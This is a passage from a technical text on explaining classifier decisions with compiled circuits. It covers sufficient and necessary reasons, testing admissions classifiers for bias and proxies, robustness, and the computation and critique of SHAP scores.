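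| Model | Nodes | Sufficient reasons | Shortest sufficient | Necessary reasons | Shortest necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, Gisette | 231 | 3,288 | 96 | 32 | 7 |
| Tree, Fashion-MNIST | 6,681 | 1,852 | 8 | 105 | 12 |
| Tree, Spambase | 189 | 36 | 5 | 17 | 4 |
| Decision graph, mooring | 14,468 | 145 | 21 | 216 | 16 |

Listing all the sufficient reasons ran out of time on 2,222 decisions, including almost half of those made by the small Gisette tree. The averages in the table leave these decisions out, so they probably understate the number of sufficient reasons. Finding only the shortest sufficient reasons ran out of time on 37 decisions. Listing all the necessary reasons failed 19 times, always on decision graphs, as we would expect from the limit for trees. The algorithm for shortest necessary reasons always finished, taking 0.03 seconds on average even on a graph with 3.7 million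 nodes.

NP-hardness therefore did little harm on these models. The times do not include computing the complete reason, but that is a single linear pass.

### Features with more than two values

If a feature has more than two values, there are several ways to change it, and a necessary reason does not specify which one works. Darwiche's tutorial has an example with three features: diabetes (yes or no), weight (under, normal or over) and blood type (A, B, AB or O). The classifier outputs yes for patients who have diabetes and meet one of these conditions:

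- they are overweight;
- their weight is normal and their blood type is A or B;
- they are underweight and their blood type is A, B or AB.

Lara has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A, so she gets a yes. The complete reason for this decision is that she has diabetes and is either overweight or type A. One necessary reason is her diabetes, and the other is her weight and blood type together. Only three of the six ways to change both weight and blood type change the decision. For example, a patient with diabetes who is underweight and has type AB still gets a yes.

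Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, solve this by allowing a reason to use any condition on a single feature that the instance meets, such as "blood type A or B". The weakest condition that we can build in this way and that still guarantees the decision is called the general reason. It is easy to define with conditioning. For each value x in the instance, we replace the current formula Δ with

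(Δ with x fixed) ∧ Δ

An instance satisfies the result if it stays in the class no matter how many of its features we set to Lara's values. Computing this result also takes linear time on or-decomposable circuits. For binary features, general and complete reasons are the same.

The general reason has general necessary reasons, which Lara's case shows to be more precise. We take the prime implicates of the general reason, leaving out any whose features include all the features of another and at least one more. This gives three:

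- diabetes;
- overweight, or blood type A, B or AB;
- underweight or overweight, or blood type A or B.

Any change that makes one of these conditions false, while leaving Lara's other features the same, changes the decision. To make the second false, she would need to have type O and be either underweight or of normal weight. To make the third false, she would need to be of normal weight and have type AB or O. Together these give three combinations of weight and blood type, which are the only ones that would change the decision if her other features stayed the same.

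General sufficient reasons are likewise more informative than ordinary ones. Ji and Darwiche describe two disease classifiers that both return yes for an overweight patient aged at least 55 with blood type A. The ordinary sufficient reasons are the same for both classifiers, but one general sufficient reason in the first is "at least 55, and type A or B", while the corresponding reason in the second is "at least 55, and type A or O".

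General sufficient reasons still do not contain everything in the general reason. Lara has two, "diabetes and overweight" and "diabetes and type A or B". Neither covers an underweight patient with diabetes and type AB, but that patient satisfies her general reason. With binary features, the complete reason, the list of sufficient reasons and the list of necessary reasons carry the same information, but here the general reason contains more than either list.

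When a classifier has more than two classes, changing its decision may not produce the desired class. Darwiche and Ji handle this by merging all the other classes and explaining why the instance belongs to the merged class.

Zhang and Darwiche apply the method to a Bayesian network that distinguishes three types of a disease. A patient with high blood pressure, a positive scan and a normal heart rate is diagnosed with type 2. Normal blood pressure alone would change the diagnosis, but only to type 1. The necessary reasons for "not type 0" show that at least two results would have to change to reach type 0. For example, normal blood pressure combined with either a negative scan or a low heart rate would be enough.

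## Questions about bias, robustness and the whole classifier

An applicant who knows the reasons for a decision may still want to know whether the college was entitled to use them. The college may want to check how the classifier treats applicants in general before it decides on anyone. The same circuits can be used to answer both questions.

### Biased decisions

Darwiche and Hirth call a feature protected if a decision should not depend on it, and give gender, ethnicity and zip code as examples. A decision is biased if changing only protected features can change it. The bias may favour the applicant or count against them.

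One of their admissions classifiers has a fifth feature, R, for applicants from a rich hometown, and this feature is protected. The classifier is

[E ∧ ((F ∧ (G ∨ W)) ∨ (¬F ∧ R))] ∨ (G ∧ R ∧ W)

To get in, first-time applicants who passed the exam need good grades or work experience, and repeat applicants who passed it need to come from a rich hometown. The college also admits applicants who failed the exam if they have good grades, work experience and a rich hometown. It admits Scott, Robin and April, who all passed the exam and have good grades and work experience.

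| Applicant | Other characteristics | Sufficient reasons for admission |
|---|---|---|
| Scott | ¬F, R | (E, ¬F, R), (E, G, R), (E, W, R), (G, W, R) |
| Robin | F, R | (E, F, G), (E, F, W), (E, G, R), (E, W, R), (G, W, R) |
| April | F, ¬R | (E, F, G), (E, F, W) |

Only the decision on Scott is biased. If he did not come from a rich hometown, the college would reject him, because he has applied before.

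The table shows this directly, because a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. If some sufficient reason contains no protected feature, it still holds after any change to the protected features, so the decision stays the same and is not biased. Conversely, if the decision is not biased, the unprotected characteristics alone guarantee it, since instances that share them can differ only in protected features. Removing characteristics from this set until no more can be removed without losing the guarantee leaves a sufficient reason with no protected feature.

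The proof also gives a fast test. We set all the unprotected literals in the reason circuit to 1 and all the protected ones to 0, then evaluate the circuit once. The output is 1 if the unprotected characteristics guarantee the decision, and 0 if the decision is biased. Scott's complete reason is

R ∧ [(E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W)) ∨ (G ∧ W)]

which becomes 0 when R does. For Robin and April, the reason (E, F, G) keeps the output at 1.

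The test requires the complete reason. For the classifier (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) and the instance X, Y, Z, the sufficient reasons are (X, Z) and (X, Y). If Z is protected, a method that finds only (X, Z) will miss (X, Y), which does not contain Z, and wrongly report a biased decision.

Changing one protected feature at a time can also give the wrong answer. Another of Darwiche and Hirth's classifiers admits applicants with good grades if they passed the exam, are male (M) or come from a rich hometown:

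G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R)

A college admits a man from a rich hometown who has good grades but failed the exam. The sufficient reasons for the decision are (G, M) and (G, R). If we change only his gender or only his hometown, the college still admits him, because one of the sufficient reasons still holds. If we change both, it rejects him. The decision is therefore biased, although neither protected characteristic is necessary for it.

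If there are few protected features, we can check a decision for bias without a circuit by running the classifier on every combination of their values. One binary feature takes one extra run. Twenty take about a million, while the same check with the reason circuit still takes one pass through it.

### Biased classifiers

A classifier is biased if at least one of its decisions is biased. The decision on Robin is unbiased, but some of the sufficient reasons for it contain R, which proves that the classifier is biased.

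The reason (G, W, R) is minimal, so the college must reject some applicant who has good grades and work experience. One example is a first-time applicant who failed the exam and is not from a rich hometown. If we change only the hometown to a rich one, all of (G, W, R) holds and the college admits the applicant, so the two decisions differ only because of the hometown.

The same argument applies to every sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. Conversely, a biased classifier makes at least one biased decision, and every sufficient reason for that decision contains a protected feature. So a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature.

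April's reasons do not show that the classifier is biased, even though she and Robin differ only in their hometown. In this classifier a rich hometown can only help, so ¬R never appears in a reason for admission. Inspecting the reasons for a sample of decisions can therefore prove that a classifier is biased but can't rule out bias. The literal ¬R does occur in the circuit that Darwiche and Hirth build for April, but setting it to 1 or to 0 gives equivalent circuits. The presence of a protected literal in a reason circuit therefore does not prove bias.

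If we have a circuit for the whole classifier, we can test for bias directly. A classifier is biased if two instances that differ only in protected features can get different decisions. This happens exactly when its function depends on at least one protected feature, because if we turn one instance into the other by changing one feature at a time, the decision must change at some step. In the smallest OBDD for a given variable order, some node tests a feature exactly when the function depends on it, so we only need to check whether any node tests a protected feature.

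We can measure the extent of the bias by counting. With R fixed to 1, the classifier admits 9 of the 16 combinations of the other features, and with R fixed to 0 it admits 3. A rich hometown never turns an admission into a rejection, so the decision depends on R for 6 combinations.

### "Even if" statements about protected features

An "even if ... because ..." statement gives a change to the instance and the complete reason for the decision after that change. For example, the college would admit April even if she had never worked, because she passed the exam, has good grades and is a first-time applicant. The statement would be false if it left out her grades.

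If several sufficient reasons remain after the change, no such statement is true. Without good grades, Scott would still get in, but his complete reason would be E ∧ R ∧ (¬F ∨ W), which no single set of characteristics can express. If he also had no work experience, only one reason would remain. The college would still admit him, because he passed the exam, has applied before and comes from a rich hometown, and this statement includes the protected feature, his hometown.

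Rejections work the same way. Jackie, an applicant, failed the exam and has poor grades. Under the original four-feature rule, she would be rejected even if her grades were good, because she failed the exam.

### Checking the function as a whole

In *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), Shih, Choi and Darwiche checked the behaviour of compiled classifiers, with case studies in medical diagnosis and educational assessment. Audemard, Koriche and Marquis extended this in *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (2020) to a list of 14 questions, some about one instance and some about the whole function. All 14 are NP-hard on unrestricted circuits. For each question, they identified operations from the knowledge compilation map that make it tractable.

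| Question | Operations that suffice | Language that allows them |
|---|---|---|
| Which features does a class ignore? | conditioning, forgetting, equivalence | structured decision-DNNF |
| Can raising a feature ever remove an instance from a class? | conditioning, forgetting, sentential entailment | structured decision-DNNF |
| How many instances does a class contain? | conditioning, counting | d-DNNF |
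| Which features do all its instances share? | conditioning, consistency | DNNF |
| What is the nearest instance with another decision? | conditioning, optimisation, enumeration | DNNF |

Conditioning appears in every row because their circuits have an output variable for each class, and fixing these variables gives the circuit for one class. Forgetting removes the variables added for gates, so it is unnecessary if the circuit contains only feature variables. Optimisation, which is not on the 2002 map, keeps only the satisfying assignments with the lowest total weight, given a weight for each variable. Darwiche and Marquis showed in 2004 that it takes polynomial time on DNNFs.

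A feature is irrelevant if fixing it to 1 and fixing it to 0 leave equivalent circuits. Comparing the two with certainty requires a common variable order or tree, but the randomised equivalence test works on any d-DNNF. Audemard and colleagues illustrate irrelevance with a forest of three decision trees that classifies fruit by whether it is sweet, green and round. The trees test all three features, but the forest classifies a fruit as a banana exactly when it is not round, so sweetness and colour are irrelevant to that class. The forest also labels one of the eight possible fruits both a grapefruit and a banana, and gives another no label.

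A function f is monotone in a feature X if f with X fixed to 0 entails f with X fixed to 1. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, give the example of a loan. If an applicant without a high income gets one, an otherwise identical applicant with a high income should too. The five-feature admissions classifier is monotone in R (rich hometown) but not in F (first-time applicant). Suppose two applicants from a rich hometown passed the exam, have poor grades and have never worked. The college admits the one who has applied before and rejects the first-time applicant. If the applicants passed the exam and have good grades but do not come from a rich hometown, the college admits the first-time applicant and rejects the one who has applied before. A designer who expected repeat applications always to help, or always to hurt, would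 find the mistake by comparing these cases.

Counting shows that this classifier admits 9 + 3 = 12 of the 32 combinations, and three quarters of the 12 include a rich hometown. These are proportions of possible applicants, not actual ones. A consistency test shows that passing the exam is no longer mandatory, because the circuit remains satisfiable when we fix E to 0, whereas the circuit for the four-feature rule becomes unsatisfiable.

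### The fewest changes that alter a decision

The robustness of a decision is the smallest number of features we must flip to change it. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, show that deciding whether a decision stays the same under every set of up to k flips is coNP-complete in general. The 2018 work on verification had already shown how to compute robustness in linear time on an OBDD.

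We work upwards from the leaves. For an admitted applicant, the 0-leaf gets the number 0, because the decision has already changed there, and the 1-leaf gets ∞. A node that tests X gets

d(node) = min( d(own branch), 1 + d(other branch) )

where the own branch is the one that the instance's value of X selects. Taking the other branch costs one flip. For Greg (E, ¬F, ¬G, W), the admissions diagram gives:

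| Node | Own branch | Other branch, plus 1 | Fewest flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| test W | admit: ∞ | reject: 0 + 1 | 1 |
| test G | test W: 1 | admit: ∞ | 1 |
| test F | admit: ∞ | test G: 1 + 1 | 2 |
| test E | test F: 2 | reject: 0 + 1 | 1 |

Greg would be rejected if he failed the exam, so one flip is enough. The 2 at the test of F corresponds to his other necessary reason, in which both his earlier application and his work experience change. If we record which branch gave each minimum, we can also read off the nearest rejected applicant.

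The same calculation works on any DNNF circuit for the opposite decision. A literal gets the value 0 if the instance satisfies it and 1 if not, and-gates add the values of their inputs, and or-gates take the lowest. The addition is correct because decomposability ensures that no feature is counted twice. The college rejected Nina, so we use the admissions rule itself, E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W). She satisfies none of its literals, so the minimum number of changes is 1 + min(1, 1, 1) = 2. We don't have to smooth the circuit first, because a feature that a branch doesn't mention can stay as it is and adds nothing to the count.

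### Conditions that a whole class satisfies

Greg's necessary reasons concern only his own admission. A global necessary reason is a condition that every instance of a class satisfies. People who want to be in the class must therefore satisfy the condition, and people who want to avoid the class can do so by violating it. A global necessary reason can also reveal bias, for example if every approved loan applicant is male.

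Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, write such conditions as an "and" of simple statements. Each statement says that a feature has a certain value, or that two features have equal or different values. The most informative condition is the one that the fewest instances satisfy. They prove that a necessary condition is the most informative one exactly when it implies every simple statement that is itself necessary. We can therefore find it by testing whether each possible statement is necessary and joining those that are. With 60 binary features, there are 3,660 statements to test.

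The running time then depends on how hard it is to test one statement. Checking a condition is NL-complete for free binary decision diagrams and in L for a single neuron with a threshold. Both classes contain problems that need very little memory, and both lie inside P, so the most informative condition can be computed in polynomial time. For neural networks with several layers, checking whether a condition is necessary is coNP-complete. Checking whether it is also the most informative is complete for D^P, the class of problems that combine one NP question with one coNP question. A compiled DNNF circuit for the output class avoids this difficulty, because we can fix the features so that the statement is false and test whether the circuit is still satisfiable.

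For the four-feature admissions rule, the most informative condition for admission is E. For the five-feature classifier, the only one is the empty condition, which every instance satisfies. All its admitted applicants either passed the exam or come from a rich hometown, but the language has no general "or", so it cannot express this. Calautti and colleagues left it out because a condition with unrestricted "or" could just list every instance of the class. Global necessary reasons can therefore detect an absolute bar, such as a classifier that never gives women a loan, but not the advantage that this classifier gives to applicants from rich hometowns.

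### What the bias tests miss

Under this definition, a classifier counts as biased if a single pair of possible applicants would get different decisions because of a protected feature, even if nobody like them ever applies. It counts as biased even when the dependence on that feature is justified, as it may be when a medical classifier uses a patient's sex. The tests detect the dependence, but a person has to judge whether it is justified.

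A more serious gap is that a classifier can ignore a protected feature and use others that go with it. Suppose the college stops using the hometown and instead records whether an applicant went to a private school (P):

E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ P)

No decision depends on R, so the classifier passes every test for bias in this section. But suppose the applicants from rich hometowns are exactly those who went to private schools. The classifier then makes the same decision on every actual applicant as E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ R), which is biased because it depends on R. If E, F and G are independent and each true for half the applicants in both groups, the college admits 1/2 of those from rich hometowns and 3/8 of the others.

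No query on the circuit alone can reveal this, because the circuit represents only the classifier, not the link between applicants' schools and hometowns. If all features are treated as independent, counting gives an admission rate of 7/16 for both groups.

Declaring P protected as well would make the tests work again, which may be why Darwiche and Hirth include zip code among their examples. But someone has to recognise the proxy first, and it may be unclear which features to stop at. Grades and exam results may also correlate with a rich hometown, and if the college protects those too, it has little left to base its decisions on.

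If we add the link as a constraint on possible applicants, the test for bias misses even direct use of R. When P and R always have the same value, no two possible applicants differ only in R, so even E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ R) passes. To detect proxies, we need a probability distribution over applicants that includes the correlations between features. If we can compile it together with the classifier, we can compute each group's admission rate by counting. A gap between the rates does not by itself show that the classifier is using a proxy, because one group may pass the exam more often.

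## SHAP scores computed by counting on circuits

A SHAP score measures how much a characteristic contributed to a decision, whereas a reason only includes or omits it. The scores of all the characteristics add up to the difference between the decision and the classifier's average output. The admissions classifier outputs 1 for Greg and 7/16 on average, so the scores of his four characteristics add up to 9/16.

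### Dividing the difference

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee named in 2017, applies a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the value v(S) of a set S of features is the expected output when the features in S keep the instance's values and the rest vary at random.

Suppose we fix Greg's features one at a time. The expected output starts at 7/16 and ends at 1, and we credit each feature with the change at its step. The credits depend on the order of the steps, so a feature's score is its average credit over all orders. For n features this gives

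$$\mathrm{SHAP}(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq X\setminus\{x\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{x\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where X is the set of all features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before x.

If each feature is independently true with probability ½, Greg's sixteen sets have these values:

| Features fixed, apart from E | v if E varies | v if E is fixed |
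|---|---|---|
| none | 7/16 | 7/8 |
| G only | 6/16 | 6/8 |
| any set with F or W in it | 1/2 | 1 |

Fixing G to Greg's poor grades changes the value in only two cases. If G comes first, which happens in a quarter of the orders, the value falls by 1/16. If it comes second, straight after E, which happens in a twelfth of them, the value falls by 1/8. The score of ¬G is therefore −1/64 − 1/96 = −5/192. The other scores follow in the same way:

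| Characteristic | SHAP score | Approximately |
|---|---|---|
| E | 91/192 | 0.474 |
| ¬F | 11/192 | 0.057 |
| W | 11/192 | 0.057 |
| ¬G | −5/192 | −0.026 |

The scores add up to 108/192 = 9/16 because the credits in every order add up to that total. A positive score means that the characteristic favours an output of 1, and a negative score means that it favours 0, whatever the decision was.

The formula sums over 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets for each feature. With 60 features that is about 6 × 10¹⁷ sets, and computing each value v(S) is itself a counting problem.

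### One pass, sorted by size

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues proved in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) that SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time on deterministic and decomposable circuits, such as d-DNNFs, if the features are independent. They gave the full algorithm in a longer version, *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021).

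The weight of a set in the formula depends only on its size, so the algorithm needs only the total of v(S) over all sets S of each size k. It computes these totals from the bottom of the circuit upwards, writing them for each gate as a polynomial in t. The coefficient of tᵏ is the gate's expected output added up over all ways of fixing k of its variables to the instance's values.

- A literal that the instance satisfies gets ½ + t, since its expected value is ½ if it varies and 1 if we fix it. A literal that the instance does not satisfy gets ½.
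- At an and-gate, we multiply the polynomials. Any choice of k variables splits into i variables from one input and k − i from the other. The inputs share no variables and the features are independent, so the expected values multiply.
- At an or-gate, we add the polynomials. At most one input is true at a time, so the expected values add up. If an input lacks a variable that another input mentions, we first multiply its polynomial by 1 + t, which is the polynomial of X ∨ ¬X.

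To get the score of G, we do this twice, once with G set to 1 and once with G set to 0. On the deterministic admissions circuit E ∧ [¬F ∨ (F ∧ (G ∨ (¬G ∧ W)))] the polynomials for Greg are:

| Part of the circuit | G set to 1 | G set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| G ∨ (¬G ∧ W) | 1 + t | ½ + t |
| F ∧ the part above | ½ + ½t | ¼ + ½t |
| ¬F, with W missing | ½ + 3/2 t + t² | ½ + 3/2 t + t² |
| Outer or-gate | 1 + 2t + t² | ¾ + 2t + t² |
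| E ∧ outer or-gate | ½ + 2t + 5/2 t² + t³ | 3/8 + 7/4 t + 5/2 t² + t³ |

The two results differ by 1/8 + t/4. The expected output is the average of the two columns when G varies and the second column when we fix G to Greg's value, so fixing G lowers the totals by half the difference. Applying the weights 1/4 for size 0 and 1/12 for size 1 gives −½ × (1/32 + 1/48) = −5/192, as before.

For one feature, the algorithm takes on the order of n² arithmetic operations per wire, where n is the number of features. With 60 features and a million wires, that is a few billion operations. Arenas and colleagues also extend it to features with more than two values and to circuits with negation gates anywhere. Explaining a rejection requires no extra circuit, because negating the classifier only reverses the sign of every score.

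### Without determinism or decomposability

When a circuit lacks the matching property, the rules for combining polynomials fail in the same way as the rules for counting. For example, the expected values at G ∨ W add up to 1 instead of ¾, and those at X ∧ ¬X multiply to ¼ instead of 0.

No other algorithm is likely to do better. The scores of an instance add up to its decision minus the average output, so we can calculate the number of satisfying assignments from them. For Greg, this is 16 × (1 − 9/16) = 7. Any fast way to compute scores would therefore also let us count satisfying assignments quickly. Counting is #P-hard both for DNFs, which are decomposable, and for decision diagrams that may repeat tests, which are deterministic.

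For DNFs, SHAP scores are harder to approximate than the count. The Karp–Luby algorithm can estimate a DNF's count to within any chosen percentage, but Arenas and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can do the same for SHAP scores unless NP = RP, meaning that randomised algorithms with one-sided error could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. For any DNF φ and new variable x, the score of x in φ ∨ x, on an instance where x is 1, is 0 if φ is valid, because fixing x then changes nothing, and positive otherwise. An estimate within 50% of the true score is 0 exactly when the true score is 0, so it would reveal whether φ is valid. A longer proof extends the result to DNFs with no negations and at most two variables per term. Even deciding which of two features has the higher score is intractable for DNFs without negations, under similar assumptions.

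Estimating a score to within a fixed amount is much easier. We can draw a random order of the features and random values for those after x, run the classifier with and without fixing x, and average the differences. After 10,000 draws, the typical error is at most 0.01. This is good enough for Greg's exam result but leaves a score such as −0.026 quite uncertain.

Researchers can also use exact scores to test the popular SHAP software, which approximates them. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) did this in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, using decision trees with six to ten features, converted to d-DNNFs. The software ranked the features correctly for only 113 of 3,200 instances. For 70% of the instances, it put at most eight pairs of features in the wrong order.

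### As hard as the average output

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020), Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues reached the same tractability result by another route, which applies to any model. They proved that, when the features are independent, computing a model's SHAP scores and computing its expected output are equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

One direction follows from the sum of the scores. The other uses a distribution in which each feature keeps the instance's value with probability t/(1 + t), for a chosen t > 0, and otherwise varies as usual. The expected output under this distribution, multiplied by (1 + t)ⁿ, is the value at t of the polynomial in the algorithm above. For example, with G set to 1, the admissions rule reduces to E. At t = 1, E is true with probability ¾, and 2³ × ¾ = 6. The polynomial in the table also gives ½ + 2 + 5/2 + 1 = 6. A polynomial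 of degree n is determined by its values at n + 1 points, so n + 1 expected outputs are enough to recover all its coefficients.

SHAP scores are therefore easy to compute for models whose expected output is easy to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues list linear regression, decision trees, sums and averages of trees, CNFs of bounded treewidth and d-DNNFs as examples. Computing the scores is #P-hard for logistic regression, naive Bayes classifiers and neural networks with sigmoid activations.

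The hardness result for logistic regression is surprising because the model only applies a smooth function to a weighted sum. The proof reduces from a number-partitioning problem that is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If the weights are small integers, we can compute the probability of each possible sum, as in the O(nW) method for compiling neurons, and use these probabilities to compute the expected output.

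How hard it is to compute SHAP scores for an ensemble of trees depends on how the ensemble combines the trees. If it adds up their outputs, we can add up their SHAP scores too, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This doesn't work for a majority vote, and *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the scores are then hard to compute. The proof uses almost the same forest that showed why some forests have no small DNNF, but here the clauses come from a 3-SAT problem, and each clause's tree also requires a new feature x to be 1. In a suitable version of the score, x gets a positive value exactly when the clauses are satisfiable. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) reports the same divide for models that add up one function per feature. Their scores take polynomial time to compute if the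 model outputs the sum, but are intractable if it outputs a class.

### When features depend on each other

Features are often dependent, and v(S) can then be defined in several ways. Suppose a college admits exactly the applicants who went to a private school (P). Half of all applicants did, and they are exactly the ones from a rich hometown (R). For an applicant with both characteristics, the output is 1 and the average is ½, so the scores of P and R must sum to ½. Conditional SHAP averages over the applicants who share the fixed features. Applicants who share R all went to a private school, so fixing R raises the expected output to 1. R and P then each get ¼, although the classifier never uses R. Interventional SHAP draws the unfixed features from their distribution without regard to the fixed ones, so R gets 0 and P gets ½.

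Baseline SHAP gives the unfixed features the values they have in one reference instance. Its scores can change greatly with the reference. When we explain Greg's admission, the score of ¬G is 0 if the reference is Nina, who also has poor grades, and −1/12 if it is someone who differs from Greg in all four features.

Van den Broeck and colleagues show that when features follow a naive Bayes model, deciding whether a conditional SHAP score exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, even for a classifier that just returns the value of one feature. If the distribution is a table of training data, computing the scores is #P-hard, although computing the expected output takes only one pass over the table. The TreeSHAP algorithm, as Lundberg and colleagues described it in 2020, therefore can't compute exact conditional scores in polynomial time under standard assumptions.

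Marzouk and colleagues show that the other two versions stay easy on simple models, even if the features follow a hidden Markov model, in which each feature depends on an unobserved state that changes from one feature to the next. For decision trees, linear regression and sums of trees, the results are:

| Distribution of the features | Conditional SHAP | Interventional and baseline SHAP |
|---|---|---|
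| independent | polynomial | polynomial |
| a table of data | NP-hard | polynomial |
| hidden Markov model | #P-hard | polynomial |

With independent features, the conditional and interventional scores are equal. In practice, TreeSHAP and the other common tools usually compute the interventional version.

In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) study models that multiply a chain of small matrices, one for each feature. An OBDD can be written this way, with each matrix recording which nodes lead to which. They show that the interventional scores of such models can be computed in polylogarithmic time on polynomially many parallel processors. For binarised neural networks, the scores can be computed in polynomial time if the number of neurons per layer is bounded, but remain hard to compute if the layers can be wide, even when there are only a few of them. Wide layers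 also make these networks hard to compile, because keeping one running count per hidden neuron allows about nᵏ combinations for n inputs and k neurons. If every neuron fires once its count reaches R, we can stop counting there, and at most (R + 1)ᵏ combinations remain. Marzouk and colleagues accordingly find that bounding both the width and R makes the scores efficient to compute even for very large networks.

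For general neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the exact scores.

### Scores for features that are in no reason

Greg's poor grades (¬G) have a SHAP score of −5/192 but appear in neither of his sufficient reasons, (E, ¬F) and (E, W). Huang and Marques-Silva call such a feature irrelevant to the decision, and argue that SHAP is misleading if it gives the feature any importance. An irrelevant feature is in no necessary reason either, so changing the decision never requires changing that feature.

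The two notions differ because sets that already guarantee the decision contribute nothing to a SHAP score. Once E and W are fixed, for example, v is 1 and stays 1 when more features are fixed. Fixing Greg's grades changes v only when the set already fixed is empty or contains only E, so that we don't yet know whether he has applied before or worked.

This kind of disagreement is common. Suppose good grades never hurt an applicant, and consider anyone admitted with poor grades. Poor grades can't be in a sufficient reason, because if the other characteristics guarantee admission with poor grades, they guarantee it with good ones too. But fixing the grades as poor never raises the expected output, and lowers it when grades are the first feature fixed, provided that grades change the decision for some applicant. The SHAP score of poor grades is therefore always negative.

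Huang and Marques-Silva give more troubling examples. The function (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃) outputs 1 when all three features are 1, and the sufficient reasons for this output are (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃). The score of x₁ is 0, although x₁ is in the first reason. Fixing x₁ raises the expected output by ¼ if we have fixed only x₂ and lowers it by ¼ if we have fixed only x₃, and the two effects cancel.

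*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes a function where an irrelevant feature has the highest score. The function outputs 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1. If all four features are 1, the output is 0 and the only sufficient reason is (x₁, x₂, x₃), so x₄ is irrelevant. If we fix s of the features x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 1, the chance that exactly one of the three is 0 is (3 − s)/2³⁻ˢ, by a formula that *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives for any number of features. For s from 0 to 3, this chance is 3/8, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Fixing x₄ at 1 raises the expected output from half of this chance to the full chance, so the score of x₄ is half the average of the four numbers, or 11/64. The other three features each get −23/192, which is smaller in absolute value.

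They prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four upwards. They also give lower bounds on how many functions have the other problems. For n features, at least roughly 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹) functions give a non-zero score to an irrelevant feature in some decision. This is only the square root of the number of all functions, or about 256 out of 65,536 for four features, so the bound does not show that the problem is frequent. The argument about poor grades is better evidence that it is, at least for the mildest version.

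### Two different questions

A SHAP score measures how far a characteristic moves the expected output, on average, as we learn about the applicant, whereas a sufficient reason contains the characteristics needed to guarantee the final decision. Greg's poor grades did count against him, even though they made no difference to the decision, so a SHAP score that reflects them is not misleading.

In the last example, the score of x₄ is positive and the decision was 0, so x₄ worked against the decision and it would be odd to find it in a reason for it. However, some irrelevant features have scores that favour the decision. Suppose a college uses the rule E ∧ (G ∨ W) and rejects an applicant who failed the exam, has poor grades and has worked. The only sufficient reason is ¬E, but the score of ¬G is −1/24, which favours rejection.

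Much of the dispute is about the word "influence". Advocates of Shapley values often cite the property that a feature without influence gets a score of 0. In Shapley's theory, a feature has no influence if adding it never changes v, and Greg's grades do change v. Huang and Marques-Silva take "no influence" to mean that the feature appears in no sufficient reason, and on that reading the property fails.

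Their practical worry is still serious. Someone who uses a SHAP ranking to decide what to change first would start with x₄, and if x₄ is 0 the function never outputs 1. It is equally unsafe to assume that a feature with a score of 0 played no part, because its effects may have cancelled out, as those of x₁ do.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies to two objections. The first is that a different definition of a reason might justify the scores. But an irrelevant feature remains irrelevant if we count only the shortest sufficient reasons, because it is in no sufficient reason of any length. The second is that a different version of SHAP might do better, but the paper reports that early experiments with baselines gave even worse results.

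### Repairing the scores

The other response is to keep Shapley's averaging and change the value function. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes one proposal, which replaces the classifier's output with 1 if it equals the decision and 0 otherwise. This helps when the classes are arbitrary numbers, but it changes nothing for an admission by a Boolean classifier, so Greg's grades keep their score of −5/192. For a rejection, it only reverses the signs. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) notes that this version does not fix the problems with SHAP scores for Boolean classifiers.

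That paper also defines a value function that is 1 if the features in S guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then the share of orders in which adding it completes a guarantee. For Greg, E completes it whenever ¬F or W comes earlier, which happens in two thirds of the orders. ¬F completes it only when E comes earlier and W later, and W only when E comes earlier and ¬F later:

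| Characteristic | Original score | Score from guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| E | 91/192 | 2/3 |
| ¬F | 11/192 | 1/6 |
| W | 11/192 | 1/6 |
| ¬G | −5/192 | 0 |

A third value function is 1 if changing the features in S can change the decision. It gives the same scores as the function that is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the decision. This is because changing S can change the decision exactly when fixing the remaining features doesn't guarantee it, so reversing every order of the features turns one calculation into the other.

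*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws of SHAP scores entirely to the original value function and adopts the one based on guarantees, which gives a feature a score of 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. These scores are harder to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva had pointed out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for d-DNNFs, so no score with this property can be computed in polynomial time on them unless P = NP. They suggested ranking features by how often they occur in sufficient reasons, with more weight for shorter ones, but this requires listing all the reasons, and there can be exponentially many. The new SHAP scores are also never negative, so they can't show that Greg's grades counted against him.

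## Comparing kinds of model by the cost of explaining them

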